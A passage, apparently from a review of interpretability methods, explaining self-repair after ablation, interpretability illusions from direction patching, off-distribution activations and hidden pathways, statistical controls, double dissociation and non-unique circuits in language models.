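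Wang and colleagues discovered GPT-2's backup heads in 2022 while working out how the model completes the sentence about Mary and John. They also found that heads that normally lower the name's score lowered it less when the name movers were removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect between whole layers. After they ablated one layer of attention heads, a later layer appeared to take over its function. Because of this, a component's direct effect and the effect of ablating it, both reasonable measures of its importance, agreed much less than researchers had expected.

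Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for compensation in ordinary text. They applied resample ablation to each attention head in Pythia-1B, a small research model, over a million tokens of its training data, and averaged the results over the 2% of tokens where that head had the greatest direct effect. For many heads in the later layers, the components that followed compensated imperfectly, so the logit usually still fell slightly.

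Rushing and Nanda traced part of the compensation to normalization, which rescales a transformer's residual stream before each block and before the final scores. If removing a head makes the stream 10% shorter, the rescaling enlarges everything that remains by about 11%. Another part came from a few MLP neurons that normally counteract the head's output and do so less when the head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

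A practical response is to look for the backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a set of already identified components, ablates the whole set, then tests which of the remaining components have become more important than they were in the intact model. This finds components that a search of the intact model would miss, but it depends on starting with the right set.

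### Repair or a standing counterweight?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of the effect called "self-repair" was present before the ablation and is not a reaction to damage. Suppose an early neuron adds 5 to the margin, and a later neuron takes its output as input and subtracts 2. Together they contribute 3. Ablating the early neuron removes its 5 but also ends the subtraction, so the margin falls by 3. An experimenter who expected a fall of 5 would say that the later neuron had repaired 2, although it had only stopped subtracting.

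An ordinary ablation can't distinguish this from a component that switches on in an emergency, because it tests only one altered value. Ahmad and colleagues therefore set the true/false neurons to a series of doses. At each dose they measured the contribution E of a later component by swapping in its value from the partner prompt, with the true/false neurons altered to the same degree there, and recording how far the margin fell. They then fitted a straight line:

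E = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the component's contribution at a dose of 0, and γ is its coupling to the true/false neurons. If γ is negative, the component works against their signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. If γ is positive, it passes the signal on and is a relay. For one neuron in layer 23 of Llama, the fit on true statements was own = −0.011 and γ = −0.032. The fitted contribution is therefore −0.043 in the unaltered model, where the neuron slightly opposes the right answer, and +0.021 after a full swap, where it supports the right answer. The measured values were −0.04 and +0.024. An emergency backup's contribution would stay flat until the signal was nearly gone and then rise.

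Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components across the four models, and 68 had a γ reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). This count tests whether the components are coupled to the true/false neurons, not whether the relationship is a straight line. The evidence for a straight line comes from doses of +0.5 and −0.5, which they ran after fixing the fits. The lines predicted these results with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. Joining the neighbouring measurements predicted them better, with about a quarter of the squared error, so the true relationship curves slightly. The response is smooth and close to a line between −1 and +1, and it levels off below −1.

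The same analysis of GPT-2's name task used heads that other researchers had already identified. Ten of them were in layers after the name movers, so a change to the name movers could affect them. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five of the supposed backup heads. The strongest counterweight by far was a head that earlier work had identified as suppressing whichever token the model is about to predict. Of the other three heads, two barely responded, and one had a curved response that became nearly straight once the experimenters also held the suppressing head fixed.

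The counterweights matter more in some models than in others. After a full swap in Gemma, one neuron in layer 38 restored 17% of what the margin had lost on true statements and 25% of what it had lost on false ones. In Llama, overriding the featured counterweight lowered the remaining margin on true statements by only 1.7%.

The evidence is strong for these tasks, but the main experiments cover only one task and read the answer from one token. Ahmad and colleagues also chose which components to test by whether their output weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about components in general. They found that normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the neurons they checked. This does not necessarily contradict Rushing and Nanda, because Ahmad and colleagues swapped values rather than deleting them, and a swap need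 not shorten the stream. Their results also don't rule out components that are inactive until an ablation, since their selection method could easily have missed them.

When testing whether a component is necessary, how much other components compensate for its removal often matters more than why they do. They may oppose the output less or contribute more to it, and the drop measured after ablation includes these changes. A small drop therefore doesn't establish that the component contributes little.

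### Effects through a normally inactive pathway

Compensation can hide a real contribution. The reverse error is also possible, because an intervention can produce the expected behaviour through a part of the network that the model doesn't normally use. This is a particular danger when researchers patch a direction and not a whole component. If a unit vector v gives the direction, the patch changes only the activation's projection onto v:

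patched activation = original activation + (projection of the other run − projection of the original run) × v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem with a tiny network. The network takes a number x, computes three hidden units with values x, 0 and x, and outputs 0 times the first unit plus 2 times the second plus the third. The output is always x and comes entirely from the third unit, because the first is multiplied by 0 and the second is always 0. The first unit does still vary with the input, and the second is still connected to the output.

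Now suppose the original input is 1, the other input is 5, and we patch along the direction halfway between the first two units, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The projections are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so the patch adds (4/√2) × v = (2, 2, 0). The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. A successful patch should produce this output, but the third unit, which carries the signal, hasn't changed. Instead, the patch has used the variation in the disconnected first unit to activate the second, which is inactive on every real input.

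This can easily happen in an MLP block. In the smallest standard GPT-2, each block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream with 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron activation space have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used the name task to test whether the problem occurs in practice. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal that identifies which of the two names is repeated by its position, and later heads use that signal to choose a name. The layer-8 MLP block lies between these two groups of heads, and earlier work had found that it contributes almost nothing.

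Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in that block's activations to change the model's choice of name, using distributed alignment search (DAS). This method adjusts a direction until patching along it produces the desired output. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction of more than 100% means the model now prefers the wrong name on average.

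| What the patch replaced | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All activations in the layer-8 MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| A trained direction in that block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A trained direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the whole block slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, while patching one direction within it removed almost half of that preference. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues dropped the part of the direction that cannot influence the output. They called the result an interpretability illusion. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with an effect of 127.5% remaining.

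Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop DAS, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the check also rejects good directions. In the tiny network, the direction that really carries the signal is (0, 0, 1). Dropping the part that the output weights ignore leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect.

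The same arithmetic gives 40% for the misleading direction, so the check reduces the genuine direction's effect more. Stretching the shortened vectors back to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their experiments, restores the full effect of both directions. With or without this rescaling, the check fails to identify the misleading direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues had noted that their labels for the network were artificial, because rotating the axes of the hidden layer makes the misleading direction the genuine one. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components, so the distinction between genuine and misleading directions is more meaningful there.

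Wu and colleagues also thought the experimental evidence was weak. The direction in the MLP block changed only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% of them right, which they took as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can fall by half without any change in behaviour, for instance when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the measure is still informative because several components often contribute to the same task, and intervening on three of them together could change the answer even if each intervention alone removed just under half of the logit difference. A more serious criticism was that, in a further experiment on stored facts, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may have encoded nothing more general than "return this answer".

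The two groups agree on most of what happens in GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, their direction changed 70% of answers when patched in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% when patched in the MLP block. The groups disagree about what to call the effect in the MLP block. Wu and colleagues regard it as a fact about the network's geometry. That is correct, and the effect shows what the weights can do when someone sets the activations in a certain way. But it is weak evidence that the model uses that direction on ordinary inputs, which is what researchers who patch a direction usually want to know.

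### Activations outside the natural range

An intervention can put a network into a state that no real input produces, as with the dormant unit in the tiny network. This can happen even when each imposed value is ordinary on its own. Suppose that the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur. Patching the first neuron's value from the (1, 0) run into the (0, 1) run gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use this example to prove that patching single neurons will eventually produce unnatural combinations for almost any shape of natural range. They also found that three common methods, including DAS, produce activations outside the natural range.

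Many of these departures are harmless. A departure doesn't affect the output if later layers ignore the dimension in which the activation is unusual, or if they use only the sign of a value and the sign stays the same. Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind.

They construct a small example with two classes of input, A and B. The network adds up three hidden units, and a positive total means class A. The third unit computes

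max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Inputs from class A have the values (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs from class B have (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The third hidden unit is 0 for all four. A common way to turn B into A is to add the class A average minus the class B average, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B input becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the third hidden unit is now 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The other two hidden units are 0, so the network outputs "A" through a unit that no real A input activates. The second B input also changes to "A", but through a unit that real A inputs do activate, and a test that checked only the outputs would count both changes as successes.

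As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when training the direction. The penalty pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended properties. In a synthetic task, this lowered their measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. But the penalty treats all departures from the natural range alike, and moving closer to that range doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. The researchers had no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

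In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models: GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit had a threshold just above the highest input it received on any test prompt, so it had no effect until an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. To see whether an intervention had succeeded through a planted pathway, they switched the pathways off and checked whether the answer changed back. They did this for about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing between "he" and "she" and between "is" and "are".

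Distance from natural activations at the patched location, the obvious warning sign, did not reliably identify false successes, which work through a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where the score is the chance that a false success looks more unusual than a genuine one, and guessing would give 0.5. The false successes therefore tended to look more natural than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

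Looking at later layers worked better. This test forces each later neuron back into the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. The score was 0.82 or higher in every model when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. It fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

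Trained directions were especially likely to use the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, between 81% and 100% of DAS's successes depended on them. DAS is optimized to find any direction that produces the right output, and the planted pathways were often easier to use than the model's own. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of successes that depended on the planted pathways from at least 98.5% to less than 5%. When Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions that carry the genuine signal, the penalty reduced the number of successes, but nearly all that remained were still false.

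Liu and Chen built these pathways themselves, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often it does. In unmodified models, they found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions by standard methods depended on neurons outside their natural ranges. The main exception was in Qwen2.5-7B, when they barred DAS from both the direction it would normally find and the main direction of variation. In that case, 49 of the 154 successes on the "is" and "are" task depended on such neurons. The low figure for standard methods is reassuring about only one kind of hidden pathway. The same test caught 80–94% of false successes when planted pathways drove neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural. Pathways of the second kind could therefore be common in real models without the test detecting them.

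## Which controls does a claim about a region need?

An intervention on a region can change a behaviour for reasons that have little to do with the experimenter's claim. For example, removing any other part of the same size might have done as much damage, or the search might have picked the region by luck. Each of the usual controls tests one of these rival explanations.

| Control | Rival explanation |
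| --- | --- |
| Random regions of equal size and activity | Removing any comparable part does this much damage |
| Unrelated tasks | The region supports something that every task needs |
| Double dissociation | One task is easier to disrupt than the other |
| Held-out inputs | The search picked up quirks of the prompts it used |
| Joint ablation | Another region can do the same job |
| Untrained network | The method finds such regions in any network |
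| Correction for many tests | Some inert components pass by luck |

### Comparison regions and comparison tasks

Suppose removing 50 neurons lowers a model's accuracy on landmarks from 90% to 60%. An experimenter can compare this with removing many random sets of 50 neurons. If accuracy usually stays near 89%, the chosen neurons matter more than most. If it usually falls to about 62%, there is no reason to single them out.

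The random sets should also match the region in activity. Neurons selected for responding to landmarks are active on landmark prompts, while many random neurons have activations near zero. If two neurons have output vectors of equal length, zeroing one with an activation of 4 changes the residual stream 40 times as much as zeroing one with an activation of 0.1. Zeroing the selected neurons could therefore do more damage just because it changes the residual stream more. A fairer comparison uses random neurons from the same layers with similar activations on the same prompts.

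Testing unrelated tasks shows whether the damage is general, but passing this control doesn't reveal what the region does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, demonstrated this on the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers understand completely. A nearly identical version ran the Atari video game system. In a simulation of the 6502's 3,510 transistors, they removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two.

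If removing a transistor stops Donkey Kong but spares the other two games tested, the transistor is necessary for Donkey Kong and selective among the three. That causal claim is true, but it doesn't justify calling the part a "Donkey Kong transistor". The chip's transistors form general-purpose parts, such as adders for binary numbers, and a game fails if it happens to need the missing part. The name would probably prove wrong as soon as someone tried a fourth game.

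Jonas and Kording suggest that their lesions of a microprocessor would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. The equivalent for a language model is a set of tasks that share most of their steps. If removing a region stops a model from naming the city the Colosseum is in but leaves arithmetic intact, the region might handle landmarks, place names or factual recall in general. Better comparison tasks than arithmetic would be naming the Colosseum's country, naming a person's birthplace, and copying a city's name from earlier in the prompt.

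### Does a double dissociation imply separate modules?

Even with good comparison tasks, one task may be more easily disrupted by damage than another. *Double Dissociation*, by the philosopher Davies, describes the psychologist Karl Lashley's maze experiments on rats. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex seriously disturbed the rats' habit of running a complex maze, but destroying as much as half of it didn't affect their running of a simpler one. The complex maze may need more of the same tissue, so this result doesn't show that each maze depends on a separate region.

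In 1955 the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a stronger test, the double dissociation. One patient fails only task 1, and another patient, with damage elsewhere, fails only task 2. Task 2 can't be more fragile in general, because the first patient can still do it. In a language model, the experimenter would remove regions A and B separately and measure performance on both tasks each time.

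A loose version of this test can mislead. Suppose two tasks draw on one resource. With 20% of it gone, a network scores 90 on task 1 and 60 on task 2. With 60% gone, it scores 20 and 50. The lighter damage hurt task 2 more and the heavier damage hurt task 1 more, so the tasks seem to dissociate. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, calls this a resource artefact. The warning sign is that the lightly damaged network does better on both tasks. To rule this out, the experimenter should also compare the two lesions on each task. Removing A should hurt task 1 more than removing B does, and task 2 less.

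Psychologists have long debated whether a double dissociation that passes this check shows that the two tasks use separate modules. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) gives a counterexample based on a reading disorder. One patient read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, and another read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Plaut's neural network converted spelling into meaning and then into sound. Cutting connections between the spelling units and the next layer mainly impaired abstract words, while cutting connections to units that clean up the representation of meaning mainly impaired concrete words. Yet both kinds of word used both sets of connections, to different degrees. Random damage to just one set could also produce either deficit.

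Bullinaria accepts Plaut's result but thinks the dispute is mostly about the word "module", since the two lesions were in different places that contributed differently to the two kinds of word. In Bullinaria's own simulations, networks that spread their processing over enough units showed only single dissociations, as long as the comparison also controlled for how often each item appeared in training. Smaller networks produced double dissociations, but only as an artifact of their size. In a network with 30 hidden units, a single connection could contribute more to an output unit than that unit's total input, so removing it could change performance in almost any way. Few connections had that much influence in networks with 100 hidden units.

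The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation can't serve as a general rule for discovering modules, although the effects of damage can still rule out particular theories. Davies holds a compatible view, that separate modules may be the best explanation of a double dissociation, depending on how well the alternatives explain the same data. Even if this debate stays unresolved, a double dissociation is useful for a local test because it shows that an experimenter can impair either behaviour while largely sparing the other.

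The result also depends on which components the experimenter tries. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained small recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, on 11 tasks from cognitive psychology, such as responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus or reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. They measured double dissociation with an index where 0 means none. On held-out data, in networks with a smooth activation function, tanh, ablating sets of neurons gave an index of 0.00. Ablating sets of perpendicular directions gave 0.37, and allowing directions that weren't perpendicular raised this to 0.47.

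So a failure to separate two tasks by neurons doesn't mean they are inseparable. Saha and colleagues also report separate directions for syntax and meaning in language models. They tested whether each set could retrieve matching sentences, but didn't ablate the directions and measure behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the model uses them.

### False finds and untrained networks

Suppose that 10,000 neurons have no effect on a behaviour, and an experimenter tests each one, accepting any result with p < 0.01. An inert neuron passes such a test 1% of the time, so the expected number of false finds is

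10,000 × 0.01 = 100

If another 50 neurons do matter and all pass, the experimenter has a list of 150 neurons, two thirds of which do nothing.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.01/10,000, or one in a million, which limits the chance of any false find to at most 1% but can also discard many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false finds among the results that pass. To hold that share to 5%, the experimenter ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/N, where N is the number of tests. All results up to that rank pass. With 10,050 neurons, the threshold at rank 50 is about 0.00025.

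Choosing a region for its measured effect can inflate that effect, so the region should be tested on held-out prompts. Suppose that 10,000 neurons are inert, but noise gives their measured effects a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The 100 neurons with the largest measured effects would average about 2.7 points on the prompts used to choose them, but close to zero on new prompts. Choosing a region on one set of prompts and testing it once, as a whole, on another avoids both the inflated effect and the need to correct for 10,000 tests. The new prompts should also vary the wording, because changing only the names in a sentence may make the test too easy.

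The best-known warning about uncorrected tests comes from brain imaging. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that apparently responded to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar exercise with BERT, a Google language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, and looked for signs of whether each review was positive or negative. Without a correction for multiple tests, several directions in its activations correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

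A correction removes the weak correlations, but the probe may still succeed. A network with random weights still passes on traces of the words it receives, and words such as "awful" are good clues to sentiment. The baseline for a probe should therefore be its accuracy on a randomized network, which can be well above chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends less drastic comparisons, such as randomizing one block, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained version of the model. Randomizing one block can show whether an effect depends on what that block learned.

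An untrained network is less useful as a control for simple ablation, because it can't name the Colosseum's city and so has no such behaviour for ablation to disrupt. This control matters more when researchers train something as part of the search, as in distributed alignment search. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which such methods were flexible enough to produce apparently successful causal explanations of random networks.

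Comparing a region with B random ones can't give a p-value smaller than 1/(B + 1). Twenty random regions are enough to get just below 0.05, but reaching one in a million would take 999,999. This is another reason to narrow the search to one region before the final test.

### A study that required several tests at once

Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, tested whether models have features that detect ungrammatical sentences and lower their probability, and defined what would count as success. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, covering 13 phenomena such as subject–verb agreement. They split the activations into features with sparse autoencoders, selected the features that were more active on the ungrammatical sentences, and set them to zero.

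Hardy and Padó counted a phenomenon as confirmed only if three things happened in the same layer. Ungrammatical sentences had to become more likely than they did when an equal number of random features were removed. Grammatical sentences had to stay almost unchanged. The altered model also had to give the ungrammatical sentences a higher probability than the grammatical ones, by a larger margin than after the random ablation. They tuned their settings on 80% of the data, kept 20% for testing, and lowered the significance threshold to 0.00025 to correct for the number of tests. The table shows how many of the 13 phenomena met each criterion along with its statistical test.

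| Model | Ungrammatical more likely | Grammatical unchanged | Ungrammatical favoured | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 270M | 13 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Using only the first criterion, Hardy and Padó could have reported error detectors for all 13 phenomena in two of the Gemma models. The other criteria ruled out nearly all of them. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, removing the features raised the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.263 and that of grammatical sentences by 0.229, so the features seem to affect the likelihood the model assigns to sentences in general. No feature worked for all the phenomena.

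The last criterion is stricter than necessary. It requires the altered model to prefer the wrong sentence outright, so a feature could selectively lower the model's preference for the right one and still fail. But in most cases the candidates also failed the requirement that grammatical sentences stay unchanged, which doesn't have this problem. The result is good evidence against these candidates, but other features, or groups of features spread over several layers, could still detect errors.

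Published circuits have also had mixed results when other researchers tested them. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tested six circuits for whether they preserve the model's behaviour, how localized that behaviour is, and whether they contain unnecessary parts. The circuits built into a model by hand did well, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

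### Several explanations that pass the same tests

A region can pass every control while other candidates also pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. Simpler logical steps can compute XOR in several ways, such as "A or B, and not both" or "A without B, or B without A".

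Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, then tested its possible circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, a circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in 536 ways that fitted the activations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results. They counted a match only if swapping activations between runs always changed the output as the algorithm implied. They found 159 matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

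As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models learn many tasks, so they may have fewer rival explanations than these networks, but nobody can enumerate their circuits to check. The counts overstate how varied the circuits are, because adding an idle connection to a working circuit can give another working circuit.

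The local causal claim that altering a region changes a behaviour can still be true even though 84 other regions could also produce the behaviour. But the experimenter can't conclude from a sufficiency test that this is *the* region responsible.

Joint ablation helps show how rival regions are related. Suppose that regions A and B can each restore a behaviour. If removing A leaves the score at 95, removing B leaves it at 96, and removing both lowers it to 30, either region can sustain the behaviour without the other, through simple redundancy or compensation. If removing A alone lowers the score to 30, B probably depends on A or lies on the same pathway. The comparison also needs random sets as large as A and B together, since removing more components generally does more damage.

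*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats redundancy of this kind as a deeper problem than chance findings, because more data won't solve it. If several explanations fit equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them and looking for interventions for which they predict different results. Méloux and colleagues add that uniqueness may not matter for predicting or controlling the model, but it does matter for finding out which algorithm the model runs.

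The audit by Lin and Liu suggests that researchers often skip this step. They found that in five of the ten papers, researchers treated a good test score as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would make the score single out one mechanism. In three more, researchers discussed the score with caveats but didn't fully separate the two questions. The remaining two papers did separate them, and both were about weaknesses in existing methods. Lin and Liu judged that none of the ten had a test that could refute the assumptions, although three had partial checks.

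A single coder made these judgments. When two coders rated the larger set of thirty papers, they agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions. Still, the remedy Lin and Liu propose takes little work. They want researchers to say whether a claim is causal, explain why the causal conclusion follows from the data, list the assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

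### New prompts, other models and further training

Passing all these tests in one setting doesn't guarantee that a region will keep its role in another. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, tested one search method on two kinds of text and three models. The method records how sharply each attention head focuses on one token in each of 2,000 texts, then groups heads that tend to focus sharply in the same texts. In each test, Xu zeroed the heads in one group and compared the change in loss with the change from zeroing five random sets of the same size. Xu calls this comparison closure. The loss is the negative log-probability of the right token, so a higher loss means worse predictions.

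| Model and text | Heads in the group | Change in loss, group removed | Average change, random sets removed | Xu's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | pass |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | weak pass |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | pass |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | pass |
| OLMoE, natural, texts used to find the group | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | fail |
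| OLMoE, natural, other texts | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 | fail |

In dense models such as OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, every token passes through the whole network, but OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of its experts. On natural text, the method at first found no meaningful groups in OLMoE, so Xu sorted the texts by which experts they activated and searched within each set. The groups from one set matched known types of head better than those from any of ten random divisions of the texts. Yet removing the chosen group improved the model's predictions, so the heads were dispensable even though the pattern of shared activity used to find them was statistically sound.

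The four passes aren't equally convincing. On natural text, removing the group cut OLMo's accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%, a large effect. On synthetic text, the intact OLMo was right only 1% of the time, so it had hardly any ability to remove. Five random sets are also too few, since the smallest p-value they allow is 1/6. For the synthetic tests, Xu drew the random sets from the same layers as the group. In the general procedure they come from the whole model, and Xu doesn't mention restricting them to the same layers for natural text. The natural-text groups were all in the first few layers, so part of their apparent importance could come from their position.

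Xu gives most weight to the right token's raw logit, which fell by 3.00 in Pythia on natural text. Xu takes the tiny change in loss as a sign that later layers rebuilt most of what the heads had supplied. A simpler explanation is that the other tokens' logits fell by about as much, which would leave the probabilities almost the same. Accuracy still fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, which is evidence that the group matters. In OLMoE, the right token's logit fell by 1.52 on the texts used to find the group. Xu describes this as the wrong direction, but it is damage by Xu's own criteria. The reported failure in OLMoE therefore depends mainly on the loss, and it concerns one search method in one mixture-of-experts model.

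The groups also depended on the text used to find them. Xu compared the groupings from synthetic and natural text within the same model, and they scored between 0.00 and 0.15, where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. Xu tested each group only on the kind of text used to find it, so we don't know whether the synthetic groups would have mattered on natural text.

An experimenter can't test the same region in a different model, because the fifth head in one model's first layer, for example, has no particular counterpart in another's. They can only repeat the search and see whether the new model has a region with the same role. Xu's results suggest that even the search method may not transfer.

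Within one model, components keep their identity during training, so Xu could follow the same heads through saved versions of each model. In the finished OLMoE, some heads attend mostly to the first token. These heads mattered long before they had this attention pattern, which researchers would use to identify them. Xu removed them at five points between 20 billion and 838 billion training tokens, and each time accuracy fell by much more than it did for random heads. Over the same period, these heads' attention to the first token rose from 4.6 times to 187 times their attention to a random position.

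The opposite also happened in Pythia. After 1 billion training tokens, the heads that would later specialize in the previous token already attended to it 74 times as much as to a random position, yet removing them slightly improved predictions. A similar attention pattern therefore isn't enough to confirm a head's role in a new version of a model, and an experimenter has to repeat the ablation. Xu's checkpoints all come from the models' original training, so they don't show whether heads keep their roles when developers later fine-tune a model for new tasks.

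## Can one ability be disabled while the others survive?

People with damage to the language areas of the brain can have severe trouble speaking and understanding sentences but still be able to do arithmetic, reason and work out what someone else believes. Such cases of aphasia, together with brain scans, have led many neuroscientists to conclude that the brain has separate networks for different kinds of thinking. The language network lies mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. The multiple demand network supports mentally demanding work, including mathematics, logic and reading computer code. The theory of mind network becomes active when people think about beliefs, desires and feelings, and another network becomes active when they predict how physical objects will behave.

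Showing that a language model has a similar division requires a double dissociation between whole abilities, not just between two tasks. So far the evidence is strongest for language and formal reasoning, and weakest for theory of mind.

### Removing a model's language units

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used the localizer that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language network. They ran models on 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words, then ranked units by how reliably they were more active on the sentences. A unit is one coordinate of the residual stream after one layer, so a model with 32 layers and a 4,096-dimensional stream has 131,072 units. In ten models, the researchers set the highest-ranked units to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing the same number of random units.

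Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" after losing its language units (the top 1%), but still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" after losing random units instead. Zeroing the top 0.125% of units lowered scores on three language benchmarks by about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. The language units also responded somewhat like the brain's language network, more strongly to real sentences than to equations, code or scrambled non-words.

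These results are good evidence that the units are necessary for language, but they don't show that other abilities survive. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without its language units can't understand its input, so it fails at anything presented in words. A person with aphasia can at least be shown a sum on paper. In an article from his university, EPFL, AlKhamissi asks whether a model that also accepts images could still identify objects or do mathematics after losing these units.

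Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) raise a different objection in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* Some units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and zeroing them can severely damage a model's output regardless of what they normally do. The localizer might have picked out these units. It ranks units by a t-statistic, which divides the difference in activity by its variability, so a large activation alone isn't enough to put a unit at the top. But the random control units weren't matched for activity, so comparing against them can't rule out this explanation.

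### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They assembled 46 tasks in four domains that each correspond to one of the brain networks above, and wrote every task as a set of minimal pairs.

| Domain | Tasks | What changes in a typical pair | How the answer changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
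| Language | 8 | "The actresses" becomes "The actress" | "stand" to "stands" |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129 becomes 130 − 129 | 3 to 1 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A rubber duck in water becomes an iron chain | "floats" to "sinks" |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali wins a competition, or loses it | "joyful" to "sad" |

The six models had 24 to 123 billion parameters and came from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. For each model, Han and colleagues used only the pairs on which it got both answers right, and they left out any task where it did so on fewer than 60% of the pairs. Guessing would get both answers right on 25% of pairs.

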